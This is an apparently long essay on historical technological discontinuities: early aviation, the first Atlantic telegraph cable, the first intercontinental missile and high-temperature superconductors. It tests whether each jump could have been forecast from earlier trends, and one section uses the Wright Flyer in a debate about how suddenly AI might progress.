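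Engines were improving too, because of the motor car. The engine of the 1901 Mercedes gave 35 horsepower and weighed about 230 kilograms, or 0.15 horsepower per kilogram. The Wrights calculated from their measurements that they needed an engine that gave about 8 horsepower and weighed no more than about 90 kilograms. The one they built gave 12 horsepower and weighed about 80 kilograms, the same ratio as the Mercedes engine.

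Someone who judged by engines alone would have expected Samuel Langley to fly before the Wrights. Langley, head of the Smithsonian Institution in Washington, had $50,000 from the US War Department and an engine with more than three times as much power per kilogram as theirs. His machine fell into the Potomac River on 7 October 1903 and again on 8 December. He lacked the Wrights' good wing data and their way of controlling the machine in the air. After their glides in the autumn of 1902, the Wrights had solid grounds to expect powered flight, about fourteen months before it happened, but few other people could judge.

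### What people expected, and when they found out

A year before those glides, Wilbur had been far less hopeful. In 1908 he said he had told Orville in 1901 that man would not fly for 50 years (quoted in Business Jet Traveler's *5 Bad Past Predictions about Aviation*). He was recalling a private conversation seven years later, after he had succeeded, but the prediction fits the poor results of the 1901 glider. If he remembered correctly, one of the best-informed people in the world overestimated the wait by a factor of more than twenty.

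The *New York Times* did worse in its editorial of 9 October 1903 on Langley's first failure, published 69 days before the Wrights flew. As IFLScience's *The New York Times Said Machines Wouldn't Fly for a Million Years* shows, the paper supposed that nature might need a thousand years to make a flying bird from one with rudimentary wings, and ten thousand from one with none. It gave mathematicians and mechanics one million to ten million years to do the same for a machine. The arithmetic is obviously a joke at Langley's expense, so it is poor evidence of what informed people thought. A second editorial, on 10 December, a week before the Wrights flew, was more earnest. Futility Closet's *Pie in the Sky* (2011) quotes its advice that Langley should stop wasting his time and money on airships and turn to more useful work.

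The astronomer Simon Newcomb argued that no combination of known materials, machines and forces could make a practical machine for flying people long distances. Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* reprinted the claim in 1911, when a pilot had just flown between those cities in stages. Newcomb had also made his case in a magazine on 22 October 1903, and *They Wouldn't Believe* gives his authority as one reason so few Americans accepted the news from Kitty Hawk. Some of the Wright brothers' acquaintances in Dayton found the reported flight too preposterous to discuss.

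Opinion was not uniformly hostile. Lienhard, a historian of technology at the University of Houston, found intense activity in an aeronautics journal of January 1903, but no sign of the Wrights. In France, by contrast, belief in flying machines was at its lowest, according to Dayton History Books, until a speech by Octave Chanute, an engineer who corresponded with the Wrights, revived it. Wilbur had given a German magazine a short article on the 1900 gliders, which led a French army captain, Ferdinand Ferber, to write to Chanute for more information. A reader who looked hard could therefore find the Wrights before they flew, but nothing in print clearly distinguished them from the many experimenters who were about to fail.

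It took more than four years for the news to be widely believed. By October 1905 the Wrights had a machine that could turn, circle and stay up for half an hour, but they stopped flying that month until 1908, as American Heritage's *How Wilbur Wright Taught Europe to Fly* recounts. Meanwhile Europeans set what they took to be records. Alberto Santos-Dumont flew 220 metres near Paris in November 1906. Almost a year later Henry Farman flew 771 metres, which Scientific American's *The Latest French Aeroplanes and Their Records* called the world record. Wilbur had flown 39 kilometres, fifty times as far, two years earlier. The magazine did not write that there could be "no further doubt" of the brothers' claims until May 1908, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission.

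### Eighty years of liners and one bomber

The Atlantic speed record had a much longer public history. Steamships began regular passenger services in the late 1830s, and their crossing time fell from more than ten days to about six by the 1870s, according to The Geography of Transport Systems' *Evolution of Powered Transatlantic Passenger Modes*. Shipping companies competed for the Blue Riband, an unofficial title held by the fastest liner in regular service, so the data from 1841 to 1909 are dense and probably fairly complete. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel* found only one jump in those 68 years, when the *Oregon* averaged 18.6 knots (nautical miles per hour) in 1884. That speed was ten years ahead of the trend, which only just qualified as a jump. By 1909 the record stood at about 26 knots, or 30 mph.

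On 14 and 15 June 1919, John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a modified Vickers Vimy bomber from Newfoundland to Ireland in just under 16 hours. AI Impacts put their speed at 106 knots, four times the ocean liners' record, and estimated that the jump equalled 351 years of progress at the previous rate.

The same series contains an even larger jump, of 1,465 years, for Columbus's second voyage in 1493. It was much faster than his first, probably because his crew had experience and this time intended to reach the place where they landed. A jump of many years therefore does not by itself show that a technology changed. The Vimy also may not belong in the series, because AI Impacts meant to include only systems that were very likely to deliver a person alive. Two other crews tried to fly from Newfoundland to Ireland in May 1919, but one came down in the ocean and the other crashed on take-off.

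The figure of 351 years also assumes that liner speeds were rising at a constant rate of about 0.22 knots a year, which was a guess in 1919. Two points from the record, 18.6 knots in 1884 and 26 knots in 1909, are enough to show how much the figure depends on this assumption.

- On a straight line, liners were gaining about 0.3 knots a year. The extra 80 knots represent 270 years of progress, and they came after ten, so the flight was 260 years early.
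- On an exponential curve, liners were gaining about 1.3 per cent a year. Going from 26 to 106 knots takes 105 years at that rate, so the flight was 95 years early.

A forecaster who fitted the curve would have called this a moderate discontinuity instead of a large one. The straight line proved closer to the later record. For 1952 it predicts about 39 knots and the curve about 46, while the liner *United States* took the Blue Riband that year at about 35. With that hindsight, Korzekwa estimated that steamships would have needed 500 years to match the 1919 crossing time. Even a jump of 95 years would have greatly surprised anyone who forecast crossing times from liners alone.

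### How the lead built up

To explain the size of the jump, Grace considered what would have happened if the 1903 Flyer had had the range to cross the ocean. Its top speed was about 30 mph, which liners reached only in 1909, so it would have been about six years ahead of the ships, too little to count as a jump. Grace added in a note that this comparison favours the Flyer, because it sets an aeroplane's top speed against a liner's average over thousands of miles, and that on a consistent basis the Flyer was probably not ahead at all. The Flyer's best flight on 17 December 1903 supports this. It flew through about half a mile of air in 59 seconds, or about 30 mph, but because it was flying into a strong wind it covered only about 260 metres of ground, at roughly 10 mph.

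Long flights in the following years show how the lead grew. For each flight, the table shows how far ahead of the liners an aeroplane would have been if it could have crossed the Atlantic at that flight's average speed, based on the straight-line trend of 0.22 knots a year.

| Flight | Average speed (knots) | Years ahead of the liners |
|---|---|---|
| Farman, November 1909 | 29 | 15 |
| Tabuteau, December 1910 | 40 | 65 |
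| Fourny, September 1912 | 41 | 65 |
| Ingold, February 1914 | 56 | 130 |
| Alcock and Brown, June 1919 | 106 | 351 |

Aircraft speed was improving quickly, but planes lacked the range to cross the Atlantic, so the gains didn't appear in the record for crossings until planes were far faster than ships. A crossing in 1910 would have been a moderate jump in speed, and one in 1914 a large one. An American crew's flight across the ocean in stages, a few weeks before Alcock and Brown, shows even more clearly why non-stop range mattered. Their longest hop covered more than half the distance in about 15 hours, but the whole journey took more than ten days, so a ship would have been faster.

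### Could anyone have dated the crossing?

Increasing aircraft range made the crossing possible, and the distance required was easy to find on a map. Grace put it at about 1,600 miles. The forecasts below use the distance Alcock and Brown flew, about 3,040 kilometres (1,640 nautical miles). Using 1,600 ordinary miles instead would bring the exponential forecasts forward by less than a year.

The table gives distance records. *Early Flight Records*, on the British industrial history site Grace's Guide (no connection with Katja Grace), lists those from 1908 and 1909. The FAI, the international federation that certifies flying records, lists those from 1910 to 1913. Afterburner's *Forgotten pioneers* describes the German flights of 1914.

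| Date | Pilot | Distance (km) |
|---|---|---|
| December 1903 | Wilbur Wright | 0.26 |
| October 1905 | Wilbur Wright | 39 |
| December 1908 | Wilbur Wright | 125 |
| November 1909 | Henry Farman | 234 |
| December 1910 | Maurice Tabuteau | 585 |
| September 1911 | Alexandre Fourny | 723 |
| September 1912 | Alexandre Fourny | 1,011 |
| October 1913 | Auguste Seguin | 1,021 |
| February 1914 | Karl Ingold | 1,700 |
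| June 1914 | Werner Landmann | 1,900 |
| June 1919 | Alcock and Brown | 3,040 |

The list mixes laps of a closed circuit with cross-country flights, which a tailwind can help, so small differences mean little. But it is good enough for a simple hindcast. Each forecast in the next table uses only the first and last records available to the observer in the chosen period, and extrapolates from them to 3,040 kilometres.

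| Forecast made in | Trend measured from | Steady percentage growth | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1910 | 1905 | early 1914 | 1934 |
| December 1910 | 1908 | early 1913 | 1921 |
| December 1913 | 1908 | spring 1916 | 1924 |
| December 1913 | 1910 | spring 1919 | 1926 |
| July 1914 | 1910 | late 1915 | 1917 |

An observer in 1910 could have said that aeroplanes would probably cross the Atlantic within about ten years, and quite possibly within four. That would have been a useful warning eight and a half years ahead, but too imprecise to give a date. By the end of 1913 the range of forecasts had barely narrowed, because the record had risen by only one per cent in thirteen months and it was hard to tell whether progress had paused or reached a limit. One forecast in the table misses the true date by about three months, but only by luck, since it depends on that pause, which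 ended within weeks, and does not account for the world war.

At the end of 1908, someone who trusted only the public records would have seen the record flight distance grow from 220 metres to 125 kilometres in about two years. At that rate, aeroplanes would have crossed the Atlantic in January 1910. Adding the Wrights' little-known flight of 1905 moves the forecast to late 1917. The brothers' secrecy had hidden the early part of the trend, which made progress look much faster than it was.

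The German flights show how close aircraft were to crossing the Atlantic non-stop before the war. In February 1914 the British magazine *Aero* predicted that someone would stay up for 24 hours before the end of the year, and in July Reinhold Böhm flew for 24 hours and 12 minutes. Afterburner notes that he flew a single-engined Albatros without refuelling. His flight was about 50% longer in duration than Alcock and Brown's. But Landmann had averaged only about 87 km/h in a similar machine a fortnight earlier, and a pilot needed to average about 125 km/h to cover 3,040 kilometres in 24 hours. A strong west wind might nearly have made up the difference.

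Then the war stopped the record flights, while armies paid for bigger engines and bombers. The crossing came seven months after the Armistice, in an aircraft designed to bomb Germany. Aircraft capable of the crossing may well have existed somewhat earlier, so the forecast of late 1915 was probably more wrong about when anyone would be free to try than about the technology.

### The *Daily Mail* prize

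In April 1913 the *Daily Mail*, a London newspaper, offered £10,000 for the first flight across the Atlantic. The offer shows that people were discussing the crossing six years before it happened, but not that they thought it was near. The paper had offered the same sum in 1906 for a flight from London to Manchester, about 300 kilometres, when the European record was 220 metres. Louis Paulhan won that prize in 1910. A newspaper gets publicity when it announces a prize and pays only if someone succeeds, so it can offer one long before anyone is able to win it.

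Still, the second offer was much less ambitious for its time than the first. In April 1913, the distance record was already a third of what the crossing required. That June, a French pilot flew 900 miles from Paris to Warsaw between sunrise and sunset, according to the RAF Museum's *World Aviation in 1913*.

Preparations are better evidence of a coming jump than prizes are. By the summer of 1914, the American manufacturer Glenn Curtiss had built and tested a flying boat for the crossing, with a planned stop in the Azores, and its crew meant to leave in August. The war ended that plan and suspended the prize. When the contest resumed in 1919, several teams shipped aircraft to Newfoundland within months. Anyone who read about them in May knew that a crossing might be days away, regardless of the liner trend. The prize helped bring those teams there, so it was partly a cause of the jump as well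 as a sign of it.

Some people who accepted that an Atlantic flight was possible thought it would not matter. One sceptic quoted by Business Jet Traveler argued that even if a machine could carry one or two passengers across, the expense would be prohibitive. This was largely true of transatlantic passenger flight for about twenty years.

### Speed in the air

The Vimy's speed of 106 knots, about 122 mph, was slower than that of a French racer which the FAI lists at about 127 mph in September 1913. Anyone who followed air racing knew almost six years before the crossing that aeroplanes could go four times as fast as liners.

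The airspeed record shows no jump in those years. It began officially in May 1909 at 34 mph, according to the RAF Museum's *World Aviation in 1909*, and increased in modest steps. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* found only one jump worth more than ten years of progress between 1903 and 1976. On 10 March 1956, a British research aircraft, the Fairey Delta 2, reached 1,132 mph and beat the previous record by more than 300 mph, according to the RAF Museum's *Fairey Delta 2*. The record had been growing by about 16 mph a year, so this jump was worth 19 years of progress. Growth then sped up to about 129 mph a year until 1965.

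Even that jump had a visible precursor. AI Impacts counted only aircraft that could take off under their own power, which excluded rocket planes dropped from bombers. One of these had flown at about 890 mph in 1947, and another at 1,650 mph in 1953. As with the Atlantic, a faster method already existed but did not yet qualify for the record.

The same improvements in aircraft produced a fairly smooth graph of airspeed, but a jump in the graph of Atlantic crossings equal to 351 years of progress at the earlier rate.

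### Breakthrough or weak prototype?

The Wright Flyer later became an example in an argument about AI. In an online discussion in September 2021, transcribed in Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano said that he expected AI to develop like aeroplanes, cars, computers and almost everything else, and that Yudkowsky seemed to expect something like nuclear weapons. When Christiano asked for another technology with such a sudden impact, Yudkowsky replied that one could as easily point to the Wright Flyer. Christiano answered that the Flyer had to improve a lot before it mattered, that flying became an industry as this happened, and that the early machines' low value was closely connected to how few people had worked on them.

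The discussion continued in Christiano, Ngo and colleagues, where Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, asked whether the Wrights had known a secret, meaning something important that others had missed. Christiano thought they knew "a bit of stuff", but that making an invention valuable usually takes a great deal of further work, and that more people join in as the rewards grow. Yudkowsky agreed that inventions often take a lot of work, but said Christiano's conclusion also required weaker predecessors that already did much of the same job, and that these do not always exist.

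Bensinger also doubted that there could be a general law that first versions are weak. How much a prototype can do depends on how the particular thing works, whether flight or a nuclear chain reaction.

The history better supports Christiano's side of the argument about importance. The first Flyer covered 260 metres, and a growing industry needed sixteen years to get two men across the Atlantic non-stop once. But the reason, as Bensinger argued, is the physics of each machine. It is possible to build a 12-horsepower aeroplane that barely leaves the ground, whereas critical mass made it very hard to build a nuclear weapon no stronger than TNT.

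Christiano's explanation for why so few people tried, that experts thought the prize too small, fits the evidence less well. Newcomb argued that long-distance flight was impossible, and the War Department considered flight valuable enough to pay Langley $50,000. The Wrights had something like a secret in their wind-tunnel data and method of control, and for several years after 1903 most of the world did not believe they had flown.

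Gradual improvement by an industry does not rule out a jump. By 1919 aviation was an industry in Christiano's sense, with years of published records, yet a single flight beat the liners' speed by the equivalent of centuries of progress at the earlier rate. Aeroplanes could not yet carry paying passengers across the Atlantic, however. The next aeroplane to improve on Alcock and Brown's speed in AI Impacts' data is a German airliner of 1938, and shipping companies went on competing for the Blue Riband into the 1950s.

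## The Atlantic telegraph and the intercontinental missile

Telegraphs and rockets also broke Atlantic speed records, but only once they could span the ocean. Telegraph wires already carried messages across land and narrow seas when a cable first joined Ireland to Newfoundland in 1858. Rockets were already much faster than aircraft when the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental missile in August 1957.

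Earlier aeroplanes were slower, so they would have made a smaller jump if they had crossed the Atlantic before 1919. But any working cable or missile would beat the old record by a wide margin, so people could predict the size of the jump much more easily than its date.

### News by steamship

In the 1850s the fastest ships took about nine days to cross the Atlantic. Hunt (2020), in *Wildman Whitehouse, William Thomson, and the First Atlantic Cable*, describes small steps to speed up the news. A ship could save a day or two by stopping at Halifax, Nova Scotia, and sending its messages ahead to New York by land telegraph. Frederic Gisborne, a telegraph engineer, wanted to save another day by extending the wires to St John's, Newfoundland. In January 1854 he took the scheme to Cyrus Field, who had made a fortune in paper. Field looked at his globe and wondered why the line should stop at Newfoundland.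 The name of his new company, the New York, Newfoundland, and London Telegraph Company, indicated the plan more than four years before the first cable.

That cable carried its first messages in August 1858. The best known, a 98-word greeting from Queen Victoria, took 16 hours. A ship takes just as long to carry a letter as a book, and Grace worked out that a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by sea. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* uses a message of 140 characters, or about 25 words. On that metric, the cable was 2,085 years ahead of the trend.

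The cable was faster than the 16 hours suggest. Workmen were lifting it in the harbour that day to look for a fault, which interrupted the Queen's message, and according to Hunt the time spent sending was far shorter. The exact speed hardly affects whether this was a jump, because the cable would have been as slow as a nine-day voyage only if each of the 25 words had taken more than eight hours to send.

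### Did earlier cables point to an Atlantic one?

The enabling trend was in the length of undersea cable that engineers could lay and send signals through. The table lists some of the longest cables of the period, using data from the Atlantic Cable website's *Cable Timeline*. A nautical mile is 1.85 kilometres.

| Year | Route | Length (nautical miles) | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1850 | Dover to Calais | 25 | Failed soon after laying |
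| 1851 | Dover to Calais | 25½ | Worked for decades |
| 1852 | Wales to Ireland | 65 | Failed after three days |
| 1853 | England to Holland | 123 | Worked, with repairs |
| 1855 | Varna to Balaklava, across the Black Sea | 310 | Worked until someone cut it |
| 1857 | Sardinia to Malta to Corfu | 700, in two sections | Failed in 1859 and 1861 |
| 1858 | Ireland to Newfoundland | 2,200 | Worked for about three weeks |

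A newspaper list from 1863, reprinted in Grace's Guide's *1863 Submarine Telegraphy*, gives the Black Sea cable's length as 356 ordinary miles, or about 310 nautical miles.

By the end of 1855 the record cable length had grown more than twelvefold in five years. An observer who extended steady percentage growth from 1850, 1851 or 1853 would have expected a cable of 2,200 nautical miles in 1858 or 1859, within about a year of the first Atlantic cable. Linear growth from the same starting years gives dates between 1875 and 1888.

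That would have been partly luck. The industry was five years old, and the length of each cable depended on which coasts people wanted to connect. The longest, across the Black Sea, served the British army in the Crimean War and had armour only at its ends. The trend also did not continue smoothly. The two sections of the 1857 cable averaged 350 nautical miles, little more than the Black Sea cable, and including them pushes the forecast back to between 1861 and 1864. The Atlantic cable that followed was about six times as long as any earlier cable.

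Length was also only one of the obstacles. Most working cables lay in shallow water, but the Atlantic cable had to lie deeper than any that engineers had attempted. By April 1861 companies and governments had laid 11,364 miles of undersea cable, of which little more than 3,000 miles worked. Past cable lengths were a better guide to what people would attempt than to whether it would last. The first lasting Atlantic cable was not laid until 1866.

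### Would the signal get through?

In a long undersea cable, the wire, its insulation and the surrounding sea together store electric charge, so a sharp pulse sent from one end arrives late and spread out at the other. William Thomson, a Glasgow physicist and later Lord Kelvin, calculated that for a cable of a given thickness, this delay grows with the square of the length.

In 1855 he applied the rule to the Atlantic. The Black Sea cable carried at most five words a minute. A cable six times as long would be 36 times slower, or about one word every seven minutes. To restore the speed to five words a minute, the company would have to make the cable six times as thick, with 36 times as much copper and insulation in every mile.

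Wildman Whitehouse, a surgeon who had taken up electrical experiments, thought Thomson's rule was irrelevant to real cables. He timed pulses through cables waiting for shipment and found a delay of 0.08 seconds over 83 miles and 0.79 seconds over 498 miles. Six times the length had produced only about ten times the delay. Thomson replied that the batteries and receiving instruments also affected the result, and that his full theory fitted Whitehouse's measurements. But he conceded that bad instruments, more than the cable, had made the Black Sea line slow. He now calculated that with good instruments, a cable of ordinary thickness could carry about 17 letters a minute across the Atlantic.

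In October 1856 Whitehouse and the engineer Charles Bright sent up to 270 pulses a minute through a 2,000-mile circuit of underground wire. Samuel Morse, the American telegraph pioneer, watched the test and declared that it had settled all doubts. But it takes several pulses to spell a word, and Morse had promised ten words a minute. When Whitehouse and Thomson first connected the whole finished cable in the summer of 1857, Morse told his wife that it managed only 20 words in 16 minutes.

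A year before the cable crossed the ocean, people inside the company had a fair idea of how fast it would carry signals if it survived. The public knew less. In May 1858, Scientific American's *The Atlantic Telegraph Cable* reported that the project's electricians were seriously worried about whether signals could pass through more than 2,000 miles of submerged wire at a useful speed.

This argument was about whether the cable would make money. A 25-word message would take 20 minutes at the speed Morse saw, or three hours by Thomson's most pessimistic estimate. Either would have been an enormous jump from the nine days a message took before the cable.

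### What investors expected

In late 1856, Field and his partners launched a British company to lay the cable. In their prospectus they promised a working telegraph by the following summer and a return of more than 40 per cent a year, and investors bought all the shares within weeks. The engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel reportedly thought that doing the job properly would cost about £2 million, almost six times the company's capital. Hunt notes that Brunel's figure was very close to the eventual total.

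The cable snapped twice in August 1857. After three more failures in June 1858, one director, a Liverpool banker and former company chairman, wanted to sell what was left and close the business. The other directors outvoted him, and two ships finished laying the cable on 5 August.

The share price gives a rough measure of what people expected. Shares that had cost £1,000 were selling for £340 before the news and over £900 the next day. If buyers assumed the company would be worth nothing after another failure, the lower price implies they put the chance of success below 40 per cent. If they thought it could still sell its spare cable, they must have put the chance even lower. The public had 21 months' notice of a specific attempt, but few people thought it would work.

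The cable worked for only about three weeks and carried 400 messages, totalling about 4,400 words. Two of the messages cancelled orders for British regiments in Canada to return to England. The last complete message arrived on 1 September, and then the insulation failed.

### Funding and repair after 1858

For almost eight years, messages crossed the Atlantic by ship again. Writings from the time support Korzekwa's view that a forecaster should have asked about money and repairs, not the trend line.

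Engineers could explain much of what had gone wrong, and each known problem had an obvious remedy. The makers had hurried, hot sun had softened the insulation before the cable left Britain, and nobody had tested the full length under water. Whitehouse had then sent pulses of thousands of volts into the already faulty cable. Thomson had also found that copper wire from one supplier conducted almost twice as well as wire from another, but too late to improve most of the first cable.

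A British committee of inquiry investigated the failures for about two years. According to PBS's *The Committee of Inquiry*, it concluded in 1861 that proper preliminary research could have prevented them, and that a carefully made and tested cable had "every prospect" of being laid successfully and lasting for years. The committee made this forecast five years before the second cable, although the public could not read the report until July 1863.

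Money was the harder problem. *Long-Sea Telegraphs*, a British magazine article from the early 1860s, said that existing materials and experience were good enough to reach the most distant civilised regions, but that there was "not the slightest chance" that a company or government would risk even half a million pounds on a long undersea cable. Investors had lost their money on the Atlantic cable. The British government had guaranteed the returns on a cable to India through the Red Sea, and now owed £36,000 a year for a line that had never carried a complete message from end to end.

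The best indicator was therefore whether anyone was paying for long cables again. After the Red Sea cable failed, governments arranged another undersea link on the route to India, through the Persian Gulf, and a London firm made the cable in 1863, according to the Atlantic Cable website's *1864 Karachi*. In 1864 Field finally found new backers for an Atlantic cable. Their cable snapped in the summer of 1865 after the steamship *Great Eastern* had laid 1,062 miles, more than half the distance.

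From then on, an informed observer could have expected success fairly soon if the money held out, though it nearly ran out. *The Man History Forgot (Part 5)* (Ash and Burns, 2021) describes how hard it was to find investors again in Britain, while Americans showed little enthusiasm after their civil war. Two British businessmen raised £600,000, and the manufacturer began making the cable at its own risk. The *Great Eastern* started laying it from Ireland on 13 July 1866 and reached Newfoundland two weeks later. The crew then went back for the cable they had lost the year before, hooked it on the thirtieth attempt and completed it too.

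AI Impacts measures the 1866 cable as another jump, of 1,335 years, because it compares it with the 1858 cable, which performed poorly. But the 1858 cable had stopped working years earlier, so for people sending messages, the 1866 cable cut delivery time from days to minutes. No one could have predicted the date of that change from a trend, because it depended on a few people's willingness to keep paying. Grace suspected that Field's persistence alone might have brought it forward by years.

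### Why the first intercontinental missile had to be fast

Before 1957, weapons crossed the Atlantic fastest by ship or aircraft, so their speed record was the same as for passengers. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* lists the Lockheed Constellation of 1945, at 288 knots, as the last aircraft to break that record. The Soviet R-7 missile flew at about 10,000 knots, a jump that AI Impacts puts at roughly 500 years of progress. The missile's speed is uncertain and may have been as low as 5,000 knots. By Grace's rough calculation, the shortest travel time for a weapon between Moscow and New York fell from about 14 hours to 24 minutes.

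A ballistic missile burns its fuel early and then coasts, like a thrown stone. Its speed at the end of the burn therefore determines how far it goes. On a flat Earth without air, a missile launched at 45 degrees, the best angle, lands at a distance of

range = v² ÷ g

where v is the launch speed and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. The shortest route across the Atlantic is about 2,600 kilometres, so the missile needs

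v = √(9.81 × 2,600,000) ≈ 5,050 metres per second

At 45 degrees its speed over the ground is v ÷ √2, or about 3,570 metres per second. That is nearly 7,000 knots, 24 times the speed of the Constellation. The curve of the Earth lowers the required launch speed by about a tenth, which makes little difference to the comparison.

AI Impacts calculated that the jump would have been worth less than 100 years of progress at the previous rate only if the missile's ground speed had been under 2,314 knots. At that speed, it would have fallen into the sea less than 300 kilometres from its launch site.

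Whether the jump counts as large still depends on whether the earlier trend was linear or exponential. AI Impacts' figures imply a linear trend of roughly 18 knots a year for aircraft. But the record rose from 106 knots in 1919 to 288 in 1945, about 4 per cent a year. Compared with that percentage growth, 10,000 knots came about 80 years early, which is a moderate jump.

The metric also overstates the R-7's usefulness as a weapon. According to the website New Space Economy, crews needed up to 20 hours to prepare it for launch, longer than the 14-hour flight it replaced, and it entered service only in 1959. The first intercontinental missile therefore brought little or no reduction in the time from order to impact, which fell greatly once later missiles could launch quickly.

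### Could anyone have predicted it?

Grace argued that someone who watched the trends could plausibly have predicted that the speed of delivering weapons between continents would jump when rockets became fast enough to cross an ocean. Rockets were gaining speed faster than aeroplanes, and a rocket that could cross an ocean would be far faster than any aeroplane that could do so.

AI Impacts lists a German V-2 rocket that climbed to 174.6 kilometres in 1944. A rocket that coasts straight up to a height h must start at a speed v given by v² = 2gh. Launched at 45 degrees with the same speed, it would travel 2h horizontally, which is about 350 kilometres for this V-2. The table compares that distance with an Atlantic crossing, again assuming a flat Earth without air.

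| | V-2, 1944 | Needed to cross the Atlantic |
|---|---|---|
| Range | 350 km | 2,600 km |
| Launch speed | 1,850 m/s | 5,050 m/s |
| Speed over the ground | 2,500 knots | 6,900 knots |

In 1944, a rocket could travel almost nine times as fast as the aircraft that would set the Atlantic record the next year. To cross the ocean, it would have needed 2.7 times the launch speed. Anyone who knew how high the V-2 flew could have done this calculation thirteen years before the R-7 and forecast a record of about 7,000 knots.

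The forecast would also have been right even if its timing had been far off. Even if aircraft had kept getting 4 per cent faster each year, they would not have reached 7,000 knots until about 2028, so a transatlantic missile at any time before about 2018 would have counted as at least a moderate jump. Grace's claim is convincing about the size of the jump.

It is much weaker about the date. Rocket range had to double almost three times from the V-2's to span the Atlantic. Doubling every two years would achieve that in 1950, and doubling every five years would achieve it around the end of 1958. The altitude record helps little in choosing between these rates. It lists V-2 flights reaching altitudes of 85 kilometres in 1942 and 174.6 in 1944, but two flights by the same type of rocket do not show how quickly designers would produce a better one.

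According to one story, US Air Force charts of speed records in the 1950s anticipated orbital speed, which the Soviet Union reached with the first satellite about six weeks after the R-7 test. The story is best treated as an anecdote. Aircraft records alone would not have pointed to 1957. Air-launched rocket planes got about 11 per cent faster each year between 1947 and 1953, and at that rate they would have reached the 17,500 mph needed for orbit in about 1976. A chart that gave a date in the 1950s must have included ballistic rockets or assumed that growth would speed up.

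Some well-informed people doubted that intercontinental missiles would soon matter. Vannevar Bush, who had directed American military research during the Second World War, was sceptical of them in 1949, mainly because of their cost and poor accuracy. Like the objections to the Atlantic cable, these were about whether the project was worth building, and they gave no reason to doubt its calculated speed.

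By then the idea was several years old. The encyclopedia article *Intercontinental ballistic missile* traces the first practical design to the German V-2 programme. But a forecaster in the 1950s did not know how far the Soviet engineers had got. The R-7's launch sites were too big to hide from American U-2 spy planes, so the US government could look for signs the public could not see.

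## High-temperature superconductors, 1986 and 1987

Physicists who wanted better superconductors had no calculation like the one that gave the speed of a transatlantic missile years in advance. A superconductor is a material that, below its critical temperature, loses all electrical resistance and pushes magnetic fields out of its interior. Extreme cold is expensive to maintain, so researchers have spent more than a century looking for materials with higher critical temperatures. They measure these temperatures in kelvins (K), which count up from absolute zero. Water freezes at 273 K. Mercury, the first known superconductor, works only below 4.2 K and needs liquid helium. A material that still works at 77 K needs only liquid nitrogen, a common industrial coolant.

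The table shows some of the record holders at ordinary pressure.

| Year | Material | Critical temperature | Size of jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1911 | Mercury | 4.2 K | – |
| 1941 | Niobium nitride | 16 K | 14 years |
| 1954 | Niobium-tin | 18 K | – |
| 1973 | Niobium-germanium | about 23 K | – |
| 1986 | Lanthanum barium copper oxide | 35 K | 26 years |
| 1987 | Yttrium barium copper oxide | 93 K | 140 years |
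| 1987 | Bismuth calcium strontium copper oxide | 105 K | 10 years |
| 1993 | Mercury barium calcium copper oxide | 133 K | – |

*Record superconductor at 22.3 K* (Cohn, 1973) reported superconductivity at that temperature in a niobium-germanium compound. The compound soon reached about 23.2 K, and nobody beat that temperature for thirteen years.

The jump sizes come from AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature*, which uses a straight line for the years up to 1986. Between 1911 and 1973 the record rose by about 0.31 K a year. At that rate, the step from 23.2 to 35 K represents 39 years of progress, but it came after 13, which was 26 years early. Much of the step only made up for the stall after 1973. If the record had kept rising at the earlier rate, it would have been 27 K in 1986, only 8 K below the actual record. The next step, from 35 to 93 K, took one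 year. At the rate through 1973, the record would have reached 93 K in about the year 2200.

Both jumps are smaller when measured against an exponential curve, about 2 years in 1986 and 34 years in 1987. But the curve fits the earlier data worse than a straight line does. The record in 1941 was 16 K, while the straight line gives 13 K and the curve gives less than 10 K.

### The supposed limit near 30 K

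Grace thought the 1986 result was surprising mostly for theoretical reasons, because physicists thought their accepted theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 K. If so, the theory gave them reason not to expect the discovery. But several people had argued for a limit on different grounds, and others had published replies years before 1986.

The accepted theory of superconductivity, known as BCS after Bardeen, Cooper and Schrieffer, dates from 1957. Electrons repel one another, but an electron moving through a crystal pulls the nearby atoms slightly towards its path, and their positive charge can attract a second electron. The two form a pair, and all the pairs move together without resistance. The critical temperature depends on the strength of this attraction, which nobody could then calculate for a new material. In *Superconductivity* (1964), Philip Anderson and Bernd Matthias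 disagreed about how much this mattered. Matthias, an experimentalist, complained that the theory could not predict whether a metal would superconduct. Anderson, a theorist, defended it. He also recalled an older theory that had set a limit of 19 K on the critical temperature. He thought that theory unsound, but its limit still held in 1964. Matthias and his colleagues broke the limit within a few years.

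One of the two main origins of the idea of a limit near 30 K was William McMillan's work in 1968, when he published a formula for the critical temperature and estimated a maximum of 30 to 40 K, according to *Dielectricity and Hard Phonons*. Pickett and Eremets (2020) pointed out in *Notes on superconducting hydrides* that McMillan had derived the formula for fairly weak attraction and then extrapolated it. His maximum also relied on the properties of the materials he had studied, so it was closer to a trend line than to a law of physics.

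Marvin Cohen and Philip Anderson made a more general argument in 1972. *Vitaly Ginzburg and High Temperature Superconductivity* (2007), a memoir by a former student of the Soviet physicist Ginzburg, gives an updated version. Let λ be the strength of the attraction between electrons and μ the strength of their repulsion.

1. If λ were greater than μ, the crystal would be unstable and its atoms would rearrange themselves. So λ can be at most equal to μ.
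2. Electrons can still pair up, because the atoms respond slowly. The second electron can feel the attraction after the first has moved away, and so avoid most of the repulsion.
3. With λ equal to μ and the most favourable speed of vibration, the highest possible critical temperature is E × e^(−4 − 3/λ), where E is the energy scale of the repulsion, expressed as a temperature.

If E is about 116,000 K, a plausible energy for electrons in a metal, the maximum is 5 K for λ = 0.5, 29 K for λ = 0.7 and 106 K for λ = 1. So a limit of 30 K depended on a guess about λ, even if the argument was sound.

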